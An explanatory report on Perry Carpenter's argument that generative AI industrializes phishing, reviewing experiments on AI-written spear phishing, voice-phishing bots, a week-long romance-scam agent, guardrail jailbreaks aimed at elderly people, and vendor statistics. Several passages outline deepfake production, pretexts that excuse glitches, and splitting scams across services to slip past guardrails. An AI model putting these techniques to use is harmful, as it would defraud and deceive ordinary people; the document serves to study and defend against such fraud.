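# Perry Carpenter's argument that generative AI industrializes phishing and social engineering

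## Who Perry Carpenter is and what the argument says

Perry Carpenter, Chief Deception Strategist at the security-training company KnowBe4, argues that generative AI has made skilled social engineering cheap, convincing and available to almost anyone. Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up information, money or access, rather than breaking into a system. Its most familiar form is phishing, in which a message, usually an email, leads to a false login page, a harmful file or a payment. Spear phishing targets one person, and vishing is phishing by voice call. All social engineering depends on a pretext, the false story and role that make a request seem reasonable. The relevant AI includes large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can write messages and hold conversations, and systems that make synthetic media, meaning artificial audio, images and video. A deepfake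 is synthetic media that shows something that did not happen.

Carpenter started out as a programmer. In *Perry Carpenter KB4-CON 2026 Q&A* (Fowler, 2026), he recalled realizing about 25 years ago that attackers kept getting past expensive technology by targeting people. He has since taken classes in theatrical hypnosis and pickpocketing. According to his KnowBe4 profile, *Perry Carpenter*, he led research on security awareness and anti-phishing behavior at the analyst firm Gartner before joining the company. His book *FAIK* (2024), on deepfakes and disinformation, was his first for the general public.

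KnowBe4 sells simulated phishing attacks, staff training and email security, and by its own count more than 70,000 organizations use it. It calls its field human risk management, which means measuring and reducing the security risk that comes from what people do, through training, prompts, procedures and technical controls. In KnowBe4's 2026 webinar *Deepfake Detection & Defense Training for Organizations*, Carpenter and a product manager introduced a feature that lets customers make deepfakes of their own executives for staff training. The company sells a remedy for the danger that Carpenter, its strategist, describes, so its figures need to be checked against other sources.

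### Skill, quality and scale

Carpenter set out the argument most fully in March 2025, in testimony to the Investor Advisory Committee of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. His prepared text, *AI, Deepfakes, and the Future of Financial Deception* (2025), sorts nearly all deception into "money" and "minds", according to whether the deceiver wants to take someone's funds or change what people believe. Phishing is mostly about money, and the claims about skill and cost mainly concern phishing.

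Carpenter argues that AI is "rapidly diminishing the skill barrier for fraud". He says tools that only elite state actors once had are now open to virtually anyone with an internet connection, so even unsophisticated criminals can produce convincing, targeted scams in bulk. A month later, in a blog post about the hearing, *Seeing (and Hearing) Isn’t Believing* (2025), he made the stronger claim that "AI has erased the skill barrier". The only source he cites for the point in his testimony is a 2023 Harvard paper on AI and the productivity of knowledge workers. The paper's experiment did not involve fraud, so it supports his argument only by analogy, though if AI helps an office worker write better, it probably helps a swindler too.

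Carpenter also argues that generative AI improves the quality of scams. He describes live deepfakes of executives as an evolved form of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses by email as a boss or supplier to get someone to transfer money. Romance scammers can now reply at any hour with messages that fit the conversation, and can appear on video calls with a false face.

Carpenter's boldest claim, made to the SEC, is that a single operation "can now conduct thousands of individualized scams concurrently". He was discussing "pig butchering", a long con in which the scammer builds a relationship with the victim and then steers them into a fake investment. He cites no source and names no operation working at that scale. Seven months earlier he had written only that AI could "potentially" engage thousands of targets at once. Both statements describe what the technology allows but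 don't establish what criminals were actually doing with it.

Skill, quality and scale matter most in combination, because attackers used to face a trade-off, which Carpenter's colleague Erich Kron describes in *AI Did Not Invent Social Engineering But It Did Industrialize It* (2026). Bulk email cost almost nothing, so a crude message was still profitable if it fooled a tiny share of readers. Spear phishing could be far more convincing, but the attacker had to research the target, learn how the organization worked, write something credible and keep up the deception if the victim replied. AI can help with each of these steps.

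Cheaper tailoring would make it profitable to target ordinary people as well as chief financial officers, who were always worth the effort. An attack is worth trying when the chance of success times the sum at stake exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose a tailored attack takes $100 of someone's time and works one time in twenty. Then it is worth trying only on victims who could lose more than $2,000. If the cost falls to $1, that threshold falls to $20, even if the message is no more persuasive.

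The word "industrialize" is Kron's, and he means that one criminal can now do work that once took a larger team or much more time, while the psychology of the trick stays the same. It is a fair summary of Carpenter's position, though Carpenter's own terms are "force multiplier" and "democratized". His nearest phrase, "industrial-scale", appears in the notes to a February 2026 episode of his podcast, The CyberWire's *The FAIK Files*, where it describes scam operations rather than AI's effect on phishing. The episode covers pig butchering and the human trafficking behind the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. This complicates the claim about scale, because it suggests that part of this trade grew large on coerced human labor, which AI would replace more cheaply.

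### What makes it possible

Carpenter gives three technical causes: multimodal synthesis, personalization at scale, and the combining of separate AI services. When a scammer combines services, each one handles only a fragment of the scam, so there is little to trigger its guardrails, which are the training, filters and usage rules meant to stop an AI product from helping with harm.

Multimodal synthesis means that AI can produce text, voice and video that fit together, so a fraudster can place the victim in a consistent false situation and respond to them within it. In the KnowBe4 webinar, Carpenter described how forgers make one common type of fake. They download real footage of a person, use a service to clone the person's voice, have the clone read a new script, and then use a tool to redraw the lips to match.

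The audio needed to clone a voice is easy to get. Speaking at the end of 2025, in Cyber Crime Junkies' *Deepfake Attacks, Voice Cloning, and Why AI Social Engineering Works*, Carpenter said that some models need only four seconds of speech to reproduce the tone and texture of a voice. Capturing the person's cadence and hesitations takes more, which he puts at roughly thirty seconds to a few minutes. He often prefers a clone made from two minutes of audio to one trained on hours of it. These are one practitioner's impressions, but they matter for the cost of an attack, since most companies have already put a few minutes of an executive talking online.

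Live fakes are harder to produce. Carpenter told the webinar audience that a good real-time voice is more difficult to get than people expect, partly because speakers hear their own words come back after a delay. Face replacement on a video call still glitches. He uses a pretext to explain away both problems. In an earlier podcast interview, Cyber Crime Junkies' *Attack of the Deepfakes*, he said his scam bots open by mentioning a faulty headset or a slow computer, which gives the victim an innocent explanation for every pause and crackle. With Fowler, he described a video version in which the scammer blames the hotel Wi-Fi, keeps the false face on screen for thirty seconds, then goes off camera and continues by chat.

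Carpenter says a technically mediocre fake can still work. This makes his argument more robust in one way, because it doesn't depend on flawless video. It also shifts the skill required from producing the video to inventing a pretext, such as the hotel Wi-Fi.

The other half of the argument is personalization at scale. An AI system can search public information about many people, pick out promising targets, and write to each about their own circumstances, with synthetic or genuine media attached. Kron adds that the message can use the jargon of the victim's trade, imitate a colleague's tone, or come in dozens of variants to get past filters. Carpenter gave the SEC no figure for how much more effective a tailored message is than a generic one, which would have to be measured by experiment.

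### The exploitation zone

Carpenter thinks better tools for deceivers matter more because other people don't adjust as fast as the tools arrive. He bases this on a picture he calls the exploitation zone, which comes from Astro Teller of X, Google's research lab. According to WorkingNation's *Thomas Friedman*, Teller drew the columnist Friedman a graph of human adaptation against technological change. Carpenter told Cyber Crime Junkies that he "stole most of it", and that the name is not Teller's.

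The graph has one line for technology, which starts low and bends sharply upward, and one for human adaptability, which climbs slowly. The gap after the technology line crosses the other is the exploitation zone. Anyone above the lower line can see who hasn't caught up and either sell them something useful or cheat them. Carpenter's example of someone who hasn't caught up is the grandparent whose microwave clock has always shown noon. He thinks most of society is in the same position with deepfakes.

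In the testimony, Carpenter puts the argument in loose mathematical terms. Technology grows exponentially and adaptation "much more linearly", so the gap between them widens at an accelerating rate. This conclusion follows from the shapes chosen for the curves. If technology grows as e^(kt) and adaptation as a + bt, the gap grows at the rate ke^(kt) − b, which keeps rising for as long as the curves hold. But in Carpenter's 2024 slides, *Reality Hijacked*, the axes are labelled "rate of change" and "time" and have no numbers. There is no unit in which one could subtract human adaptability from technology, so k and b have no values. The diagram is a schematic and can't be used to determine how wide the gap is or whether it widened last year.

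The graph drew criticism when Friedman printed it in a book. Gizmodo's *I Swear to God This Is a Real Graph* complained that none of the graph's quantities is defined, and pointed out that rapid change isn't new, since 8 percent of Americans had a television in 1950 and 59 percent had one in 1954. The complaint about definitions is right and also applies to Carpenter's version. The television figures are a weaker objection, because people can buy a television quickly without quickly learning to doubt what they see on it.

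Carpenter's argument depends only on most people not knowing what a cheap tool can do today, while the people who would cheat them do know. This is a narrower claim than the graph makes. Surveys and staged attacks can test it, and it might be true now and false in five years. Because the graph's curve is exponential, it rules out people ever catching up, yet Carpenter himself expects them to change. He told Fowler that society will end up disbelieving whatever it sees by default. He doesn't think this will help much, since people will disbelieve selectively and keep the views they already had, but the graph doesn't account for even this limited adaptation.

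### From "weapons-grade" tools to "a lot of work"

Carpenter's emphasis has shifted over three years. On November 2, 2023, he published "The Role of AI in Business Email Security", which Security Boulevard's *Perry Carpenter* page summarizes as saying that email security poses unique difficulties and AI can help with some of them. AI appears there as a tool for defense, but Carpenter had already thought about attackers, since by his own account he had been following generative AI with deception in mind from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

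By August 2024 Carpenter was writing entirely about attackers. He had just entered AI voice bots in a phone contest against experienced human callers, and in *Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing* (2024) he wrote that "weapons-grade deception capabilities" were within reach of virtually anyone online. He had built the system from commercial services that cost $0 to $20 a month each. He also wrote that where the human callers had an edge, it came from strategy and pretext, which could also be put into the LLM's prompt.

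He was more careful at the end of 2025, when Cyber Crime Junkies asked him about a reported 2,000 percent rise in deepfakes. He said some of the rise came from starting with very small numbers, though he had no doubt that the increase was real and rapid. He also said that the story around a fake, with its supporting emails and calls, will separate amateurs from advanced attackers.

Then, in May 2026, he told Fowler that deepfake scams "where companies lose millions take a lot of work". Scammers go for the least effort and the best payout, so he expected a great deal of low-grade deception that wears away at trust, plus "a weapons-grade deception or two" that people spend weeks or months planning. (The line in the same article about deepfakes being easy for "even the lowest-level cybercriminal" is Fowler's, from the introduction.)

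As far as the tools go, this is not a correction. In the KnowBe4 webinar, posted only four weeks before the interview, Carpenter was still saying that curiosity, persistence and at most $20 a month will get anyone deepfakes they can weaponize "at the level of a nation state actor". His demonstration in that webinar is more telling, because the software was cheap but the fake also took an editor's judgment and a fair amount of his time. He played a short, convincing clip in which a podcast guest praises him to the show's host. To make it, he had generated several takes of each line, spliced the best pieces together, added the sound of a breath, and kept one speaker off screen until her gestures matched her words.

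Carpenter has corrected himself on operations, at least in wording. In 2024 he used "weapons-grade" for something almost anyone could have, but by 2026 he used it for something a few people might carry out after months of preparation. The SEC testimony is closer to the 2024 usage, since it describes the falling skill barrier as "facilitating the execution of high-level scams". The two positions can be reconciled, because weeks of planning with AI may replace work that used to take longer or was impossible, and Carpenter never told Fowler that the work hadn't shrunk. But the testimony would lead a reader to expect expensive frauds to become common, while the interview suggests they will stay rare.

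The later version is more believable, and it changes which evidence counts. The testimony leads with the Hong Kong employee who wired $25 million after a deepfake video conference. Carpenter in 2026 would class that as a scam that takes a lot of work, so it is weak evidence on whether deception has become cheap. Better evidence would be how much it costs to tailor an ordinary phishing message, how often such messages work, and whether small losses are multiplying.

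## Experiments on how well and how cheaply AI deceives people

The phone contest that Carpenter's voice bots entered in August 2024 was a kind of experiment. In the contest, held at the hacker conference DEF CON, contestants call unsuspecting people and score points for the information they get out of them. The organizers had added an event that matched the bots against a human team, and each side had 22 minutes. They called it the John Henry Competition, after the railroad worker of American legend who raced a steam drill.

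The humans beat the bots by 1,500 points to 1,450, although the bots met 17 objectives and the humans only 12. Everyone in the room had assumed that the bots had won, but the humans averaged 125 points per objective and the bots about 85. Carpenter credits the humans' pretext, which let them go for the valuable items at the start of the call, while the bots had to build up to them.

He may well be right, but the 50-point margin makes it hard to tell, since one more answer of average value would have given the bots the win. Carpenter asked at the time whether a bot could perform at the level of an experienced social engineer, and answered "DEFINITELY". In his SEC testimony seven months later, he said the contest had proved it. The two 22-minute sessions can't prove that, because they included too few calls to estimate either side's success rate. They do show that a bot built from cheap commercial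 services can talk strangers into giving up information on a live call. Unlike the controlled studies that followed, the contest used people who hadn't volunteered.

### Email

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring how much tailoring improves a phishing message. The researchers recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups. The control group got ordinary spam, toned down until email providers let it through. The second group got emails written by human experts, and the third got emails that an AI tool had researched and written by itself. For the fourth, the researchers checked the tool's work and corrected it where they saw a need.

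The tool first uses an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the web for the target and write a profile of the person's projects, interests and collaborators. The agent usually stops after two to five sources. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then turns the profile into an email, following a long prompt that draws on standard persuasion techniques such as authority and scarcity. The profiles were accurate and sufficient for 88 percent of targets. Both models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

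The table shows click rates and hourly profits. Heiding and colleagues calculated the profits using their middle assumption about how many clicks earn the attacker money.

| Type of email | Clicked the link | Human time per email | Profit per hour, US wages | Profit per hour, world-average wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 min | −$33.10 | −$0.80 |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 min | −$31.10 | $1.20 |
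| AI alone | 54% | 1 min | $65.70 | $98.00 |
| AI with human checks | 56% | 4 min 24 s | $7.40 | $39.70 |

The AI's emails got more than four times as many clicks as the spam. Some of that gap must come from better writing and a better pretext, but personalization clearly helped. About 40 percent of the answers from the two AI groups named it as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group and none in the control group.

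The tie between AI and experts is weak evidence that they are equally effective. With about 25 people in a group, a measured click rate of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 35 to 72 percent. The experts' email was also less tailored. It invited the reader to join a cross-disciplinary research project, which would suit a wide range of academics, while the AI wrote about each person's own work. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who got the faulty version, 72 percent clicked, which leaves only about five clicks among the other 13. Without the error, the AI might have gotten more clicks than the experts. But nobody in the experiment got an email from an expert who had studied them personally, so AI has not yet been shown to match the most careful spear phishing.

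The difference in cost is much larger. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target to do the research and writing by hand. The tool did the same work for about four cents in model fees.

Their profit model multiplies the click rate by the share of clicks that lead to a payment and by the average payment, then subtracts costs. They put the average payment at $136, from an industry estimate, and the share at 2.35 percent. At a click rate of 53.8 percent, an AI email brings in about $1.72. The attacker spends five cents on the model and the sending domain, and about 58 cents on a minute of labor at the average US wage. An expert's email brings in $1.73 but takes half an hour of labor, worth about $17, so labor accounts for nearly all the difference in profit.

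Heiding and colleagues put the gain at up to 50 times for large campaigns, but this number is not very reliable. At world-average wages, their hourly figures imply a gain of about 82 times under the middle assumption and about 36 times under the most favorable one. At US wages the expert loses money, so there is no meaningful ratio. The 2.35 percent is a typical rate at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers, and they used it because nobody has credible figures for phishing. The model also leaves out the time a criminal spends turning a click into cash. Under the most pessimistic assumption, with US wages, even the fully automated attacker loses $11 an hour.

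### Phone calls

Phone scams tend to succeed more often than email scams, but each call has traditionally required a human caller. In *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) built a bot called ViKing to test whether software could replace the caller. ViKing transcribes the victim's words, sends them to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and speaks the model's reply in a synthetic voice from the company ElevenLabs.

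The researchers couldn't ethically call real victims, so they hired 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a mix of public and confidential details. Each participant took three calls from ViKing, one of which was an attack. In that call, the bot posed as a partner company's CEO, an IT specialist or someone from HR, and tried to get the CEO's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number. Fifty-two percent of participants gave up the information.

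The rate depended heavily on warnings. Among the 60 people whom the researchers told only to act professionally, 77 percent disclosed. The figure was 58 percent for those who heard that secretaries shouldn't share sensitive information with unknown callers, and 38 percent for those who also got examples of what to protect. A final group watched a video saying that phone scammers had already targeted the company, and 33 percent of them still disclosed. (A warning of this kind is a very short form of staff training, given minutes before the attack.)

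Role-play probably inflates all of these numbers. The password was fake, so participants lost nothing by giving it away, and they were playing secretaries, whose job is to be helpful. The main experiment also had no human callers, so the 52 percent doesn't show whether bots do as well as people.

ViKing casts doubt on one of Carpenter's inferences. He concluded from his targets' lack of hesitation that they had "no inkling" they were talking to a machine. After the ViKing calls, the researchers revealed that the callers had been AI and asked participants when they had first suspected it. About 82 percent said immediately or after a few exchanges. If their memories are right, at least a third of all participants suspected a bot and still gave it what it asked for. Hindsight may have influenced their answers, but the calls did contain clues. In a quarter of them, the average silence before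 each reply was longer than 2.1 seconds, the sort of flaw that Carpenter's faulty-headset story is meant to excuse.

A much larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, July 2026), surveyed 4,100 US adults, each of whom heard a recording or read a transcript of one call. The scams included a fake MasterCard or Gmail support call, a request for a donation, a call from the police about a grandmother, and a call from a sister in distress. The calls used voices from six AI systems and, for comparison, from humans.

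Of the participants who got an AI call, 16.5 percent said they would comply or were unsure. The figure rose to 36 percent for the sister in distress, whose voice was an ElevenLabs clone. These are survey answers, so they don't measure how people would behave on a real call. Participants weren't under pressure from a sobbing relative, which would tend to lower the figure, but they also didn't have to hand over any money, which would tend to raise it. Counting unsure participants as compliant also raises it.

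The comparisons within the survey are more useful than the totals. The post *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, which summarizes the paper, reports that the best AI voices did about as well as the human ones in many conditions. How persuasive the caller seemed was the best predictor of compliance, whether or not the listener thought the voice was AI. A donation request read by a human reached nearly 33 percent compliance, close to the rate for the cloned sister's voice. This fits Carpenter's view that a mediocre fake can succeed if the pretext is good.

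Listeners correctly labeled AI voices as AI about 70 percent of the time, but they recognized human voices as human only 24 to 46 percent of the time. They suspected most voices, real or not, of being AI, and listeners who used AI often were no better at telling the difference.

### A week of texting

Carpenter's claim about thousands of simultaneous scams concerns pig butchering, in which most of the work is weeks of friendly conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested whether an LLM can do that work. Their 22 participants, recruited through a university and its networks, believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant texted with two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person, and the other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet,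 a model from early 2025.

A plain chatbot would have been easy to spot, since it answers instantly in long, flawless paragraphs and never writes first. So the researchers built software that splits the model's replies into short messages, adds typos and delays, and summarizes each day's chat for use the next day. After a long silence, the software also decides whether to send a friendly message to restart the conversation.

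On the last day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform. The agent persuaded 46 percent of participants and the human 18 percent, a difference of about six people. Participants also trusted the agent more, by 3.78 to 3.31 on a five-point scale, according to Greenberg's (2026) WIRED report on the study, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*.

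That headline overstates the experiment's result. Greenberg writes that the researchers describe the human partner as an expert in romance scams, and KnowBe4's *AI Chatbots Are More Effective at Building Trust Than Human Scammers* (2026) reported the result to the company's readers. But in the paper, the human partners are university recruits with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect that real scammers would do better. The two requests also differed. The human suggested a puzzle game, while the agent asked people to try an app it claimed to have written. Trying a friend's own app is a favor, so the agent's better pretext may explain some of the gap.

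The difference in trust is harder to dismiss, and probably comes from the agent's attentiveness. Participants sent most of their messages to the agent and described it as a good listener who took an interest in everything. One called its company "almost addictive". A person who texts strangers for work will struggle to stay that attentive for a week, let alone with many people at once.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking, though they didn't test how many such relationships one operator could run. All 34 interviewed about AI from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Fewer than 35 percent described attempts to automate the work, such as pilots in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported an agent that handled the whole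 trust-building stage alone.

Such an agent would have plenty to do. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money, a step that insiders considered too important to automate. Even an operation with thousands of simultaneous chats would therefore need skilled people to finish each successful one. Carpenter's claim ("can now conduct thousands") is plausible for the chats alone, but these interviews contain no evidence that anyone was running that many at once.

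The insiders attributed the delay to trafficked workers still costing less than access to the models. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that the compounds also make money by ransoming the workers.

### What a call costs

The same calculation as for email, applied to a single phone call, shows how much the profit depends on wages. ViKing's attack calls lasted 109 seconds on average and cost 38.5 cents, most of it for the synthetic voice. As an illustration, if one call in 200 ended in a payment of $136, the figure from the email study, the average call would bring in 68 cents, for a profit of about 30 cents.

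At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, a human caller would cost about $1.08 for the same 109 seconds, including phone charges, and the scammer would lose 40 cents. At the world-average wage of $2.25 that Heiding and colleagues use for email, the call would cost about 10 cents and the scammer would make 58 cents, nearly twice as much as with the bot. These figures ignore the time a human caller spends waiting between calls, and the bot's cost is based on an older model's prices. Still, a bot that costs much less than an American caller can cost more than a badly paid caller elsewhere, and an unpaid caller would cost even less.

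The July 2026 phone study shows the same pattern at US wages. It estimates that a human caller loses $27 an hour, while the two best AI voices, Sesame and ElevenLabs, earn between $1 and $3. At an assumed development cost of $16,120, the ElevenLabs version would have to make calls continuously for 226 days to pay for itself, and the Sesame version for 655 days. Several other systems lost money.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main risk from AI phone scams today is "the economics of automation" rather than superhuman persuasion, though they don't rule out such persuasion in future systems. The email results also support this, since the AI got about as many clicks as the experts in less time. These findings support the part of Carpenter's argument about scale, which Kron's word "industrialize" describes well. There is less evidence that AI makes each deception better than a skilled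 person could. The romance study comes closest to showing this, but it compared the agent with beginners.

The evidence is mixed on how much skill an attacker still needs. The AI emails let someone with no talent for writing do about as well as an expert, and Carpenter's bots needed only cheap subscriptions and prompts of about 1,500 words. But the $16,120 in the phone study is the cost of 260 hours of a machine-learning engineer's time, and Heiding and colleagues use the same estimate for their email tool. AI coding tools have probably reduced that since. Even so, automating thousands of deceptions, rather than a handful, has required engineering skill in place of writing skill, so "erased" is too strong a word for what AI has done to the skill barrier.

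## Model safeguards and the record of real attacks

Criminals, like the experimenters, have to get AI models to help with deception. Carpenter told Cyber Crime Junkies that voice and video companies such as ElevenLabs and Synthesia are trying to build safeguards, but that a good number of bad actors will always get past them. In August 2024, the day after the phone contest, he demonstrated a bot with its guardrails disabled that could play a kidnapper.

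Bypassing safeguards is often unnecessary. Carpenter wrote that the contest bots needed no such tampering. They ran on ordinary commercial services, and he told the language model openly that it was competing in a vishing contest. Because this was true and the contest was legitimate, the model's cooperation doesn't show that it would have helped an admitted thief. But the model had no way to check his claim. An AI company that wants to serve security testers will have trouble refusing people who pose as them.

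Checking is harder still when a scammer combines services. In the SEC testimony, Carpenter describes an LLM that writes investment advice and a separate voice service that reads it out on fraudulent calls. He wrote that in such a system "no single component is responsible for the resulting harm".

He is right that no supplier sees the whole operation, but the LLM's provider sees a lot of it. In a phone bot like ViKing, the provider handles the full conversation, including the request for a password. It doesn't know who is on the line or whether they have agreed to a test, but it is better placed to notice a fraud than the voice company, which gets only the caller's half.

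### What guardrails achieve

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, found that six leading models differed widely in how readily they refused to write scam messages aimed at older people. The researchers then sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer got one to three emails, 268 in all. Twelve people, or 11 percent, clicked a link.

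A click led straight to a page explaining the study, so the 11 percent doesn't show how many people would have lost money. The study also had no human-written emails for comparison. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, and getting several messages within a few days may have made them warier than usual. The emails were templates, which may be one reason the click rate was so far below the 54 percent in the email experiment, where the AI wrote about each reader's own work.

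Even so, the result supports Carpenter's basic point. Models with guardrails wrote the emails, and some of the people who received them clicked. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

The differences between models matter because a criminal who meets a refusal can try another model. Two of the six models, from DeepSeek and Meta, are also free to download, and no company can close the account of someone who runs a model on their own computer. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) found products on dark-web markets that offered AI help with crime for $4.73 to $3,000. These are asking prices, and they don't show that the products work. But there would be little market for them if mainstream AI helped with everything, so guardrails probably cost criminals something.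 That cost looks small next to the $16,120 of engineering time that the phone study allowed for building an automated system.

AI companies can also watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, and that Anthropic described similar work the same year. A ban at least delays an operation while it finds new accounts or another model. OpenAI's count doesn't show how much fraud the bans prevented, because it leaves out any networks the company missed. Heiding and Lermen consider these voluntary efforts inconsistent, and suggest that governments require such monitoring and hold companies liable for losses when their safeguards are inadequate.

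Carpenter is cynical about the reports. He told Cyber Crime Junkies that a report "can almost read like a press release", because it advertises the tool's power and lets the company say it stopped the criminals. He gives the LLM companies some credit for publishing. He had looked for similar reports from makers of voice and video tools and found none, which he attributes to the stronger public reaction when someone misuses a face or a voice. If he didn't miss any, the public record has the least information about the tools that produce deepfakes.

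Much criminal use, such as the routine writing that scam-compound workers do with ChatGPT, would be hard to catch under any policy. A friendly text to a stranger looks the same whether the sender is lonely or running a scam. Heiding and Lermen make the same point about phishing detectors, which can't infer intent from content alone. A provider may notice that one account is befriending 40 people at once, but only by looking at the pattern across messages, because each message is harmless on its own.

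### How much phishing uses AI

In April 2026, KnowBe4 announced that "86% of Phishing Attacks are AI Driven". The underlying report gives the figure as 85.8 percent of attacks over six months, based on data from the company's own security products. KnowBe4 describes the finding more loosely on the report's question-and-answer page, where it says the attackers used AI "in some form within their phishing campaigns". It doesn't explain how it detects the AI or define "in some form", which could cover a campaign in which AI translated a single sentence.

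The wording has become stronger. MediaPost's *Phishing For AI* reported that an earlier edition found that 82.6 percent of phishing emails "exhibited some use of AI" in a period ending in February 2025. By 2026 the wording was "AI driven", although the share had barely changed.

KnowBe4 says that people and LLMs both write phishing emails now, which it calls "a blended approach". Its evidence is that the average phishing email has grown from 497 characters in 2022 to 1,011. The increase fits with AI writing, since LLMs tend to be wordy, but people can write long emails too. The company also estimates that AI-driven attacks are seven times more efficient than attacks that rely on manual research, but it doesn't show how it reached that figure.

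The 86 percent figure is believable if it means roughly that most phishers now use AI for something. It doesn't establish that AI wrote the emails, that the emails fooled more people, or that the attacks wouldn't have happened without AI.

KnowBe4 was more skeptical in an earlier, undated blog post that draws on 2023 data. It stated that generative AI was "not yet widely used" by attackers. The suspected AI emails that customers had reported were longer and more polished than older ones, but the scams were the same. KnowBe4 concluded that whether AI explained the recent surge in phishing "is not a question that we can answer". Its later report puts AI's share at 79.9 percent for 2024. Use may have jumped, but the two documents probably also measure different things. The post covered emails that read as if an LLM had written them, while the report counts any use of AI.

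The post also makes a good argument that better writing does not always help the attacker. A crude email puts off careful readers, so the people who do reply are the easiest to cheat. When a person has to handle the replies, this saves the scammer from spending hours on someone who will back out at the end. If AI can handle the replies, a failed conversation wastes very little of the scammer's time, so the scammer can try to attract more cautious people.

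Hoxhunt, another company that sells phishing training, has measured how well AI phishing works rather than how common it is. Sjouwerman (2025) reports in *AI-Powered Spear Phishing Can Now Outperform Human Attackers*, a post on KnowBe4's blog, that Hoxhunt found AI 31 percent less effective than humans in 2023, 10 percent less effective in November 2024, and 24 percent more effective in March 2025. These are relative figures, and Sjouwerman doesn't give the underlying rates. If the human emails in March 2025 caught 4 people in 100, for example, the AI emails would have caught about 5.

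The direction of the series is more informative than the exact point at which AI overtook people, and it agrees with the independent email experiment, in which AI did about as well as experts. Both vendors benefit from customers who worry about AI phishing. But Hoxhunt's researchers acknowledged that they could point to few real cases. In spring 2025 they described AI spear phishing by real criminals as "typically bespoke campaigns", known mostly from anecdotes in the media. At about the same time, KnowBe4 found some use of AI in more than four-fifths of phishing emails. Both accounts can be true only if most of that use fell well short of what Carpenter warns about.

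### Deepfakes and losses

Carpenter's SEC testimony opens with two survey figures on deepfakes. In a May 2024 Deloitte study, 25.9 percent of executives said their organizations had experienced at least one deepfake incident. In a survey by Regula, which sells identity-verification technology, 92 percent of companies had lost money to a deepfake, CFO Magazine reported in November 2024. Carpenter cites the Regula figure as an even higher estimate of the same threat.

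A company has to experience a deepfake incident before it can lose money to one, so losses should be rarer than incidents, but in these two figures they are more than three times as common. The surveys must have reached different kinds of company, covered different periods or used different definitions. Carpenter doesn't tell the SEC who answered either survey, so his audience couldn't tell which. Deloitte's percentage is also a share of executives, so several at one large firm could have reported the same incident.

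Taken literally, Regula's 92 percent figure would mean that deepfakes had already cost nearly every company money by late 2024. KnowBe4's 2026 report suggests that they were a small part of the threat more than a year later. Deepfakes made up just under 5 percent of call-based attacks on the workplace chat program Microsoft Teams, and 65 percent of those used static audio clips rather than anything live. The measures differ, since a company counts as a victim after falling for just one deepfake, but Regula's figure is still very hard to believe.

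Carpenter's caution about counts that start from small numbers also applies to the growth rate in KnowBe4's own figures for all phishing on Teams. The monthly average of reported attacks rose more than fivefold in the year to March 2026, from 1.7 to about 9.

Individual cases show more clearly what criminals do with the technology. The $25 million Hong Kong fraud of early 2024, in which all the executives on the call were synthetic, proves that a staged meeting can fool an employee with access to a great deal of money. A deepfake romance scam better illustrates Carpenter's argument about cost. He cites an October 2024 CNN report in a footnote, which says that, according to police, the scam took $46 million from men across Asia. The money came from many ordinary victims, as one would expect if AI makes deception cheaper.

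KnowBe4 once hired a fake worker, an episode that Carpenter connects with North Korea. He told Cyber Crime Junkies that the company noticed about five minutes after the employee started work, and that the only deepfake was the photo submitted to HR. He said KnowBe4 and other technology firms now often get several fake applicants for a single opening. One of the hosts described a small client that had judged 10 of its 15 interviews fraudulent.

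Carpenter also described applicants who use their real names and faces but read an LLM's answers off a screen. A survey about deepfakes would miss these applicants, even though their deception relies mostly on AI. KnowBe4's 86 percent figure, by contrast, is too broad because it counts almost any use of AI, however trivial.

Financial losses would be the best measure of harm, but the totals don't separate out fraud that used AI. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures for 2024, when Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud of all kinds. That is about $33,000 for each of the roughly 147,000 victims, compared with the $136 per successful phish assumed in the email experiment. People are more likely to report large losses, but the gap suggests that much of the money is lost to frauds that are longer and more elaborate than a single malicious link.

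Heiding and Lermen also cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which found that reports of high-loss impersonation scams in this age group more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. ChatGPT came out almost three years into that period, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

### Phishing kits for rent

Criminals were industrializing phishing before they had LLMs. They could rent kits that supplied fake login pages and automated much of the attack. In *KnowBe4*, an interview for the review site Expert Insights, Kron told Witts (2026) that this trade "is not new" and that it lets people with little skill get into cybercrime. Carpenter attributes nearly the same effect to AI.

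KnowBe4's 2026 report describes a group, which it traces to Vietnam, that used a rented kit to run hundreds of phishing campaigns. In one, the group sent 8,037 emails in a day. KnowBe4 says the kit made this possible "without manual intervention". The emails claimed to come from IT support or a document-signing service, and the group sent them indiscriminately. The campaigns reached an industrial scale without the personal tailoring that AI is supposed to add.

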